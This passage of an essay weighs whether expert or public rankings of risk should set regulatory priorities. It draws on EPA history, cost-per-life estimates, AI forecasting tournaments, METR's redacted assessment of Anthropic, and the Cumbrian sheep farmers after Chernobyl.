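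Other value-driven fears deserve less respect. Kahan asks whether surgeons with HIV should have to warn their patients. Some patients fear infection from a surgeon but accept much larger risks from the operation. He suggests that their fear may express condemnation of people they associate with AIDS. He accepts that we can judge an emotion by the values behind it, so finding a value behind a fear doesn't settle whether the law should follow it.

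The model of beliefs and weights resolves part of this dispute. Sunstein is right that regulators shouldn't copy the public's factual mistakes, such as greatly overestimating how often an accident happens, even if those mistakes suit people's worldviews. But giving unfairness more weight than experts do isn't a factual mistake, and Kahan and Slovic are right that technical knowledge gives experts no authority to overrule people who do so. A survey that measures only how worried people are combines their beliefs and weights, so a regulator can't tell which parts of the answer to correct.

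Differences in beliefs and weights are hard to separate in practice because values influence both. Kahan argues that people reject evidence when accepting it would threaten their group's commitments. Contrary to the assumption in the invented example, an information campaign might then fail even to change the public's beliefs. He thinks evidence is more persuasive when it comes with a policy that people already like, and reports that individualists and hierarchists became more receptive to evidence about climate change when nuclear power was the proposed remedy. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work generally. Sunstein's critics also concede that there may be other grounds for his remedy, since cost-benefit analysis could keep the law out of divisive fights over whose way of life it endorses.

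### Which explanations fit AI

The German study of 71 statements tested both people's beliefs and how much weight they give to risk and benefit in their overall opinion of AI. It doesn't show how much weight the public or experts give to unfairness, deaths or dread when they decide which risk is worse.

The evidence on beliefs is more useful for explaining the rankings. Public and expert ratings of the likelihood of the 71 developments had a correlation of 0.73, so the groups broadly agreed but differed on some important items. Experts thought it much more likely than the public did that AI would favour certain groups of people, and much less likely that humans would lose control of it. Two of the most notable differences in ranking therefore match differences in belief. This doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the rankings, because experts might also care more about discrimination, and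 the survey didn't ask about that.

Brauner and colleagues also found that people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for experts. Psychologists often take this pattern as a sign that people judge both risk and benefit by their general feeling about a technology. If so, the public relies on that feeling more than experts do. Kahan points out that the same pattern would appear if people were expressing their values, so the correlation doesn't favor either his explanation or Sunstein's.

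The survey measured neither dread nor cultural worldviews, so it can't show whether they affect how people rank AI risks.

Other research conflicts on whether knowledge makes people less worried. According to Brauner and colleagues' review, Novozhilova and colleagues found in 2024 that people with more technological skill and experience of AI trusted it more. In the same year, Lee and colleagues found that people who were better educated, more interested in politics and better informed about ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI. A ministry that taught the public about AI to calm them might therefore leave them better informed and more worried.

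## The case for letting expert rankings govern

People who want experts to set priorities usually reason as follows:

1. Money, staff and legislative time are limited, so whatever one risk receives is no longer available for another.
2. Experts estimate the harm from each risk, and how much of it a measure would prevent, more accurately than the public does.
3. When public alarm decides where the money goes, some people therefore die whom the same money could have saved.

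The first premise is hard to dispute. The argument also assumes that spending on risk should prevent as much harm as possible, regardless of who suffers it or how. Someone who rejects that assumption might still accept the conclusion if the number of avoidable deaths were large enough. The case for expert rankings therefore depends largely on how many lives are at stake and whether experts are better judges of harm.

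### Reilly, Breyer and Sunstein

William Reilly, EPA's administrator, made the mildest version of the argument. In *Setting Environmental Priorities*, EPA Journal's 1991 issue on the role of science, he recalled Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan telling him not to let the agency "become transported by middle-class enthusiasms". Reilly compared the government's approach to a game of Space Invaders, with a new set of controls fired at each problem as it appeared on the screen. About 100 congressional committees and subcommittees claimed a share of environmental policy, and the laws seldom required EPA to seek the largest overall reduction in risk.

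Reilly wanted the agency to compare all its problems by risk, but only as far as the law allowed, and he promised to keep enforcing existing laws. He also hoped citizens would learn to think about risk more like scientists do. If they did, the two rankings would converge and nobody would have to choose between them. Under his proposal, experts would advise and persuade, while Congress kept the final say.

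Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, had less faith in persuasion. His book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) describes a cycle in which the public misjudges risks, Congress responds with strict, detailed laws, agencies fill gaps in the science with cautious assumptions, and the resulting rules alarm the public again.

Breyer found three faults in this system, and Driesen (2001) examines each in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*. The first was "tunnel vision", where an agency pursues one goal so far that it does more harm than good. The second was that agencies chose what to regulate more or less at random, and the third was inconsistency. Breyer's best-known example of tunnel vision came from a case he had heard himself, about a waste site in a New Hampshire swamp where no children played. The soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts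 of it on 70 days a year. The government wanted a company to pay about $9.3 million to remove the last traces of contamination, which would have raised that number to 245 days.

To prevent such cases, Breyer proposed a small, prestigious corps of civil servants who would rotate through EPA, Congress and the White House budget office during their careers. They would compare risks across all agencies, move resources from small risks to large ones, and have some protection from political pressure.

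Cass Sunstein relied more on cost-benefit analysis, a procedure that converts a rule's effects into money and compares them with its cost. In *Risk and Reason* (2002), he argued that it could correct for both fear and neglect. He wanted agencies to use it routinely, supervised by the White House office that reviews major regulations, which he ran from 2009 to 2012. Sunstein allowed the public more influence than Breyer did in one respect. He thought officials should take account of values that people still held after reflection, though they should disregard people's factual mistakes.

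The history of American pollution law gives these proposals mixed support. Driesen notes that by 2001 several recent Congresses had forbidden EPA to spend money on climate change, a risk that the agency and its scientific advisers ranked high. Breyer had this kind of interference in mind, but his civil servants couldn't have spent money that Congress refused to provide.

Hazardous air pollutants are an example for the other side. Congress left EPA to choose which ones to regulate, and the agency regulated seven in two decades. In 1990 Congress listed 189 and generally required EPA to regulate them. Cost-benefit analysis hasn't worked well in this field either. Two laws, on toxic substances and on pesticides, required EPA to weigh costs against benefits before acting. Requiring numbers before regulating gives companies a reason not to produce them, and companies resisted handing over data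 on health effects. A court overturned the agency's ban on asbestos, and EPA regulated only a handful of the thousands of chemicals that might have needed regulation.

### The estimate of 60,000 lives

The most famous figure in this debate comes from *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), by Tammy Tengs and John Graham, who founded the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. They examined 185 life-saving measures, including medical treatments, safety equipment and limits on toxic chemicals, and estimated each one's yearly cost in the United States, the deaths it prevented and how widely it was used. Together the measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and prevented about 56,700 deaths.

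Tengs and Graham then calculated which combination of measures would prevent the most deaths for the same total cost. That combination would have prevented about 60,200 more deaths than the existing pattern of spending, which Graham called "statistical murder", and would have cut the average cost of preventing a death from roughly $377,000 to $183,000.

Politicians and commentators often repeated the figure as the death toll from irrational environmental regulation. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out that most of the environmental measures on the list had never taken effect. Agencies had rejected many of the most expensive ones. Abandoning a rule that was never adopted frees no money for anything else. Tengs and Graham accounted for how widely each measure was used, so this objection weakens their total less than it weakens the lesson others drew from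 it.

Heinzerling also examined an earlier table of regulatory costs, compiled by the economist John Morrall, which Breyer had used in his book. Some rules on the table appeared to cost enormous sums for each life saved. Part of the reason was that Morrall discounted future lives at 10 percent a year. Cancers often appear decades after exposure, and at that rate a death prevented in 30 years counts as

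1 ÷ 1.1³⁰ = 0.057,

or about one-seventeenth of a death prevented today. A rule that costs $5 million per life saved then appears to cost about $87 million. Whether to discount lives at all, and at what rate, is a value judgment, and a reader who saw only the final table would not have known that Morrall had made it.

Driesen's more basic objection is that inefficient results don't prove that anyone had bad priorities. A law student may fail a course because she never studied, or because she studied hard and couldn't understand it. Similarly, an agency may fail to control a serious hazard because a court stopped it. To judge an agency's priorities, we have to look at what it chose to work on. Driesen adds that Breyer's measure counts only the deaths a rule prevents, and leaves out illness and damage to ecosystems.

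Critics who say society misallocates its resources also seldom explain whose resources they mean. Congress gives EPA money to write and enforce rules, but companies pay most of the cost of obeying them. If EPA relaxes a rule on factory emissions, the factory's owners keep the savings, and none of the money goes to vaccinating children. An agency therefore could not have saved the extra 60,200 lives just by changing its priorities. Somebody would have had to collect the money, through a tax for example, and spend it on the better measures.

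These criticisms don't refute the whole argument. The cost of saving a life varies so much between measures that moving some money between them would surely help, and the Superfund clean-ups that cost more than $100 million for each cancer prevented are a plausible place to start. But Tengs and Graham didn't measure how much of the waste was due to public alarm. A cheap medical treatment may be underused because patients have no insurance or doctors are slow to adopt it, and giving experts control of the regulatory agenda would fix neither problem.

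### Hazards that do not yet exist

Bernard Goldstein, a physician and toxicologist who had run EPA's research office in the 1980s, contributed to the same 1991 issue of EPA Journal as Reilly. He objected to risk-based priorities because he worried that ranking the risks we can measure would lead the agency to neglect preventing hazards that do not yet exist.

Suppose government scientists review a new solvent before a company manufactures it and find that it would poison the people who handle it. The company drops the plan. The solvent never appears in any ranking, because there is no exposure to measure, and an official who allocates money by the ranking will see no reason to pay for the next review. This is harder to correct than the problem with residual risk. If an agency has controlled discharges into a river for years, its analysts can estimate what would happen if it stopped, but they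 can't make that estimate for a chemical nobody has thought of yet.

Congress faced a legal version of this problem in the 1970s, when a federal court suggested that EPA could list an air pollutant for regulation only after showing that it actually damaged health. According to Driesen, Congress promptly amended the Clean Air Act to let the agency act on pollution that might "reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public.

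Even for hazards that already exist, measurements can change quickly. In an example from Reilly's own article, NASA scientists reported in April 1991 that the ozone layer over the United States had lost almost 5 percent since 1978, nearly twice what researchers had believed a few months before. EPA raised its forecast of additional American deaths from skin cancer over 50 years to as many as 200,000, which was 21 times its earlier figure. Reilly noted that the new estimates could be off by 25 percent in either direction, a much smaller change than the revision EPA had just made.

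Yet the agency's scientific advisers had already ranked ozone depletion high in 1990, because of its extent and duration. Experts can therefore prioritize a risk correctly even if their numerical estimate of it is badly wrong, provided they don't rank by that estimate alone.

An agency that ranked only measurable AI harms would put fraud with cloned voices far above an AI system escaping human control. Breyer's metric, dollars per life saved, would be useless for the second risk because nobody knows how many lives a given safety measure would save. An agency could instead ask experts to judge the unmeasured risks, as the Delphi study did. That answers Goldstein's objection, but the second premise then needs support from something other than death statistics.

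### How well experts have forecast AI

One way to test the second premise is to compare experts' past predictions about AI with what happened. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. They answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 were known.

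The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects; QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened.

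| Result achieved by AI | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But the experts may have done better more because of enthusiasm for technology than because of insight. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

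Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, which would put them at about the third percentile. This is good evidence that experts predict better than the public, but not that subject knowledge explains the difference, since superforecasters without it did just as well.

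Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. A government that wants expert forecasts should therefore ask a large panel and use the median, rather than rely on one eminent adviser.

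An earlier contest gives some reason to think that subject knowledge helps once experts can see their mistakes. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), professional superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and they kept underestimating it in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports instead that experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did. Both accounts can't be right if they describe the same groups, but they agree that nearly everyone expected too little progress. In another survey in mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, machine learning experts thought it would take years for AI to write a high school history essay.

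The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects forecasts from 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, and asks superforecasters and the public the same questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that experts expected faster progress than the public did on most questions. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of US working hours by 2030, compared with 10 percent for the median member of the public. On a test of very hard mathematics problems, the experts expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030, and the public expected 50 percent.

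The experts disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues asked them how much of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter expected more than half, while another quarter expected less than 10 percent. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. A minister who consulted only one expert could therefore get a very different forecast from the one another expert would give.

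Other surveys show that the public worries more about AI than experts do, but in the panel the public expected AI to improve more slowly than experts did. The public's worry therefore can't come simply from higher expectations of AI, and persuading people of the experts' forecasts might well increase it.

### Why a good record says little about catastrophes

Forecasts of test scores and hydrogen prices can be wrong in ways that everyone soon sees. Forecasts of rare disasters are different. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100 each year, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. These two people could have completely different priorities. After a year without a catastrophe, we can compare how probable each of them thought that outcome was:

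0.999 ÷ 0.99 = 1.009.

A year without a catastrophe favours the second expert's estimate by less than 1 percent, so it would take roughly 250 such years in a row to favour it by ten to one. A single catastrophe would immediately favour the first expert's estimate by ten to one, but by then it would be too late to use the answer.

Larger probabilities are a little easier to check. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If none happens by then, the evidence will favour an estimate near zero over the panel's by only about 1.3 to 1 (1 ÷ 0.785). Neither a few calm years nor the members' credentials can settle whether the panel was right.

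The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so their accuracy on everyday events doesn't help in choosing between estimates of long-term dangers. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the chance of that at 9 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent.

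The simple rules did well for a related reason. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a rule that always predicts no change gets these right. It would also correctly predict no catastrophe every year until the first one happened.

Ranking AI risks requires judging which harm would be worst, and none of the four AI questions listed above covered that, either. Still, the errors in those forecasts may have affected rankings. Some risks, such as discrimination by hiring software, come from systems that companies already use. Others, such as AI helping to design a biological weapon, depend heavily on how capable future systems become. Experts who underestimate AI progress will probably rank the second kind too low.

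Expertise in machine learning may not help much with ranking AI risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts knew little about basic AI safety ideas, and those who knew least were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have made the others more worried, or worried people may have been more inclined to learn them. Either way, a panel of skilled programmers doesn't necessarily have professional knowledge of the risks.

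Experts could build a more relevant record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on events six to 24 months ahead, with organisers tracking which kinds of forecaster do best. If the questions covered actual harms, such as losses from AI-assisted fraud or the number of serious cyberattacks, the results would show whether experts can rank the more common AI risks correctly, but would not test their rankings of the rarest ones.

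### Experts' interests and private evidence

An expert who estimates harm accurately may still have reasons to misreport it. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI earn their living by building it, and ranking their products among the greatest risks could cost their employers a lot of money.

In Pew's survey of AI experts, 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. McClain and colleagues found that the two groups had similar confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, so university experts weren't just more cynical about institutions in general. The survey doesn't show why company experts trust the industry more. They may see its safeguards up close, people who distrust the industry may choose other jobs, or company experts may want to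 think well of their own work. Whatever the reason, a ministry that recruited its advisers mainly from companies would get a more trusting panel than one that recruited from universities.

Murphy and colleagues found no such gap in forecasts, which did not differ systematically between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only about a quarter of the industry group worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the result is weak evidence about the firms with the most at stake. Still, it suggests that working in industry affects experts' opinions of companies more than their predictions about technology.

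Company employees also have evidence that nobody else can see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

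Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's published conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. How fast AI can improve itself affects how high many other risks should rank, and an outside expert who wants to know that speed must now either trust METR or guess.

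This case also supports the usual reply to worries about bias, that independent reviewers and open declarations of interest can limit it. METR's staff saw Anthropic's private data and disagreed with the company in public. They judged that its August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been blunter in May about the previous report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

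The safeguards were imperfect. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, which would have provided direct evidence of the company's priorities.

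Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out rules meant to reduce such problems. For example, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Rules like these are easier to apply to an outside evaluator than to a public official whose work overlaps with a company's business. Matt Clifford was chair of ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, when he accepted a role at Anthropic in 2026. Officials agreed that he could stay if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit the company. In a letter published by the House of Commons (2026), the chair of Parliament's science committee called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve. Two days later Clifford decided to resign. The science minister, McDonald (2026), explained that during Clifford's last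 two months ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the government every fortnight.

Another remedy is a mixed panel. The *Reducing Risk* committee included people from General Motors and the Environmental Defense Fund, who presumably leaned in opposite directions. Mixing works when the members' biases differ, but it doesn't correct errors they share, and in the 2022 tournament both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Members also can't weigh evidence they haven't seen. On a panel about self-improving AI, the company's researchers might be the only people who knew the relevant facts, and the other members would have to take their word for it.

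A British parliamentary committee has been trying to get around this difficulty by asking Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that reasons for not publishing the evidence did not justify keeping it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If the committee gets one, its members will be able to check METR's reasoning themselves. They will probably need help from specialists to understand it, and some of the best qualified will work for AI companies or rely on them for access.

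## The case for letting public priorities govern

The case for letting the public's priorities govern depends on four claims: that choosing which harms count is a value judgment, that people who bear a risk should have a say in accepting it, that lay people know things experts miss, and that decisions made without the public lose its trust and fail. None of these claims requires the public to predict better than experts, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament the public predicted much worse.

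In 1990 Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the EPA, sorted the arguments for public participation into three groups. The normative argument is that rule by technical experts is incompatible with democratic ideals, whatever its results. The claims about values and consent belong in this group. The substantive argument is that lay judgments about risk can be as sound as experts', and the instrumental argument is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. The National Academies later used the same distinction in *Understanding Risk*. The distinction is useful because proof that experts judge risks more accurately would weaken the substantive argument but not the normative one.

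In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl made a general case against "guardianship", his term for rule by a knowledgeable minority. Guardians would have to know which goals are worth pursuing as well as how to reach them, and Dahl saw no reason to think that technical training teaches anyone the right goals. He accepted that citizens may delegate decisions to experts, as long as citizens keep final control. Writing about technology policy, Laird (1993) similarly argued that highly technical decisions need not be exceptions to democratic practice.

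### Which harms count

Jonathan Lash co-chaired the committee that wrote *Reducing Risk* and did not oppose ranking risks. But he argued in EPA Journal in 1991 that even perfect calculations of risk would not settle the main question. Someone first has to decide whether to count illness as well as death, whether future lives matter as much as present ones, and how to compare harm to people with harm to ecosystems.

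Frank Mirer, who directed health and safety for the United Auto Workers, added another choice that scientific evidence can't settle, between reducing a high risk to a few people and reducing a small risk to many. Suppose 1,000 farm workers who spray a pesticide each have a 1 in 100 chance of getting cancer from it, while 100 million people who eat the crop each have a 1 in 10 million chance. Each group can expect ten cancers. Anyone who wants to protect the workers first is giving weight to fairness, and toxicologists have no more expertise in fairness than the public does.

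The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) to treating experts' estimates as the real risk and everyone else's as mere perception. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic more bluntly called defining risk "an exercise in power", because a different definition will probably put different solutions first.

These arguments don't show that the public's ranking should replace the experts', because a lay ranking contains factual mistakes as well as values. An official could agree with Lash completely, take the weights from the public and the estimates from experts, and end up with a list that differs from both groups' rankings.

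Mark Sagoff, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, explained in the same issue why people might reasonably put a smaller risk first. According to FBI statistics, terrorists killed or injured no one in the United States from 1987 to 1989, while lightning killed more than 200 people. Americans worried more about terrorism because it shows contempt for the principles of civil life. The acceptability of a risk, Sagoff wrote, "may depend less on its magnitude than on its meaning". He thought people rightly resent careless dumping of hazardous waste more than radon because radon is nobody's fault.

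Terrorism is a poor example, though, because someone who cared only about expected deaths could have worried about it in 1989. Three quiet years may have resulted from efforts to prevent attacks, and they reveal little about the risk of rare, large attacks. The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, as many as lightning would kill in about 45 years at the rate Sagoff cited.

Waste and radon make a better test. Suppose the same money would prevent 20 deaths from radon or five from waste. Anyone who chooses waste must count each death from it at least four times as heavily as a death from radon because of how it came about. Some people would accept that weighting, but fewer would accept a hundredfold one, and Sagoff didn't say where the limit should be. He also pointed out that EPA can penalise irresponsible polluters, which suggests that it could express the public's anger through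 fines without taking money away from radon prevention.

### Whether to rank at all

Lawrie Mott, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, thought nobody should be choosing between these hazards at all. Mott predicted that priorities based on relative risk would "quickly lapse into environmental triage", with the top three, five or ten problems getting attention while the rest were neglected. Triage makes sense on a battlefield, where doctors can't get more help. But a rich country can enlarge its environmental budget, and debating which programme should lose money to another distracts people from that option.

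Other contributors to the issue replied that there was not enough money. Peter Guerrero of GAO cited a federal deficit approaching $300 billion and new legal caps on spending. Lee Thomas, who had commissioned EPA's first ranking, wrote that making everything a priority amounts to having no priorities.

Guerrero's answer applies only while budgets are tight, but attention stays limited even when they grow. In a single vote, Congress could double the budget of an office that tests AI models. The office would still have a limited number of biologists who understand the models, and its director would still have to decide what they should test this month. That justifies ranking problems but not dropping the lowest-ranked ones, and legislators can still conclude that the whole budget is too small. Mott's objection also applies as much to the public's list as to the experts', because the sixth problem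 is neglected whoever chooses the top five.

### The consent of the people at risk

McCloskey (1988), in *Debating the Problems That Underlie Pollution Control Problems*, set out the consent argument as American environmentalists saw it. They objected to companies that take chances with other people's health for profit and without permission. They accepted that people choose some dangers, such as smoking, and they weren't asking for a life without risk. People try to limit the total risk in their lives, and an unexpected chemical in the neighbouring lot upsets their plans.

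Taken literally, the argument would let one person block any power station or motorway, because each puts somebody at risk and everyone at risk would have to agree. The usual substitute is a majority vote, but the majority may face none of the risk. McCloskey gives the example of incinerators that solve a city's waste problem but expose small communities to dioxin. If 51 percent of a city of one million approve the incinerator and all 1,000 residents of the town beside it object, the plan still wins with about 51 percent of the combined vote.

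The consent argument therefore supports giving the town a larger say, compensation, or a right to refuse, but it gives little support to a national ranking. The same problem arises with AI. Biased decisions may mostly harm minorities, who could be outvoted on how much bias matters. In the Pew survey, the public ranked biased decisions last of seven concerns, although more than half were still highly concerned about them.

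Foreigners and future people have no vote. Bob Traxler, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded EPA, worried about this in 1991. He wrote that Congress has to respond to the people it represents, and that if they don't perceive a threat such as global warming, the result could be stalemate. But experts don't necessarily protect people without a vote any better. An analyst who discounts future lives at 10 percent a year gives almost no weight to deaths 50 years from now, whereas many voters care about their grandchildren.

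### What the sheep farmers knew

The best-known evidence that lay people can know things experts miss comes from Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto upland pastures there. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. In June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. It promised that the ban would last three weeks, then extended it indefinitely. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on long interviews with the farmers.

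The scientists had based their forecast on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it from plants. Cumbria's hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. Officials lifted the last restrictions in June 2012, 26 years later (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*).

Farmers noticed other mistakes immediately. Scientists tested whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the ground would reduce contamination. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of it. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Experts also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but hill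 farms have so little of it that one farmer said the valley would "be reduced to a desert in days".

But the farmers didn't know everything. Wynne doesn't report that they warned anyone about soil chemistry, the subject of the most expensive error. Some ecologists told his team that they had known about the problem and warned the government, whose advisers thought more like physicists. A better choice of scientists might have been enough to prevent the error. Many farmers also believed that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex. Scientists insisted that it came from Chernobyl, citing the ratio of two radioactive forms of caesium, which changes with age. They later admitted that only about half of it did. The rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 reactor fire at the Sellafield site, so each side had been partly right.

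Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argued that the farmers were not really lay people, because they had learned from long experience how sheep behave on those hills, even though they had no formal credentials. Only small groups have this sort of knowledge. It justifies consulting a few hundred farmers but not polling the country, since the average Londoner knows no more about hill sheep than a government physicist does. Collins and Evans wanted to keep such expertise separate from political rights, which everyone has regardless of what they know.

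It is also hard to tell how often local people know better. In another Cumbrian case, officials used helicopters to look for half a million missing sheep during the 2001 foot and mouth epidemic. A local interviewed for *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* explained that the sheep didn't exist. The officials were searching in May with old figures from a June count, when there are many more lambs. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* describes conflicts like these as favourite sites for research. If researchers seek out clashes between experts and locals, they will collect few cases in which the experts were right and nobody complained.

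For AI, the equivalent of the farmers might be bank staff who deal with cloned-voice fraud, or people whom a welfare agency's software has wrongly flagged for cheating. They may know about harms that no database records. But nobody, including them, has comparable experience of an AI system escaping human control.

### Trust

When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted the scientists' account of the caesium, many talked about the 1957 fire. The farmers were explaining that the authorities had been secretive about the fire and might be hiding something again, but the interviewers at first thought this didn't answer the question.

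American regulators faced similar suspicion. Fiorino, in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), described plans for hazardous waste facilities that were stalled by local opposition and standards for toxic chemicals that were delayed by lawsuits. If opponents can block a policy, the best policy on paper may achieve less than one that people accept. Suppose an expert plan would save 100 lives if adopted but has a 40 percent chance of surviving opposition, while a plan closer to the public's wishes would save 70 and has an 80 percent chance. On average, the expert plan would save 40 lives and the popular plan 56.

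Whether participation improves those odds is less certain. Fiorino himself writes that the American participation movement of the 1960s and 1970s often replaced discussion with litigation and may have made conflict worse. In Cumbria, working together did help. Nisbet reports that farmers felt empowered when they assisted with measurements and discussed the results, and that they came to trust researchers from a local institute who were open about uncertainty, though they remained deeply mistrustful of central government.

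Consultation also did not end the restrictions quickly. In talks in 1997 about alternatives to monitoring, farmers and other groups rejected many of the proposals, and the controls stayed for another 15 years. The decisive change came when the food safety agency reassessed the danger to consumers and estimated that even people who ate a lot of the lamb would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, well below the usual public limit of 1. This result came from measurements, though officials discussed it with farmers before lifting the controls, which may have helped the farmers accept it.

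Deferring to public fear can also be expensive. Nicholas Reding, a Monsanto executive, wrote in EPA Journal that his company had promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent, partly because people feared them, even though its data showed no health risk. Monsanto had an interest in saying so, but if Reding was right, the company was spending money on its reputation that did little for anyone's health.

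### How easily opinions about AI move

Officials who want to follow the public's priorities need those priorities to stay stable long enough to act on them. Three measures of perceived threat from AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). Critics of the AI safety movement suspect that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. If so, whoever controls the headlines could change which risks the public ranks highest.

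In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this suspicion through three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various outcomes.

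The items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which suggests slightly that the items distracted people from those harms, but there was no such fall in the third, larger experiment. Across all conditions, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

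In the third experiment, the measured effect on beliefs about catastrophe varied with the answer scale. It was 0.25 points on the five-point scale, about 6 percent of the range, and 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, about 3 percent. Only the five-point result remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

Their findings count against a simple version of the distraction theory, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also judges largely unsupported. But the participants rated each kind of harm separately, so their concern about both could rise together, whereas institutions have to divide limited staff time between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, institutional agendas and regulators' attention.

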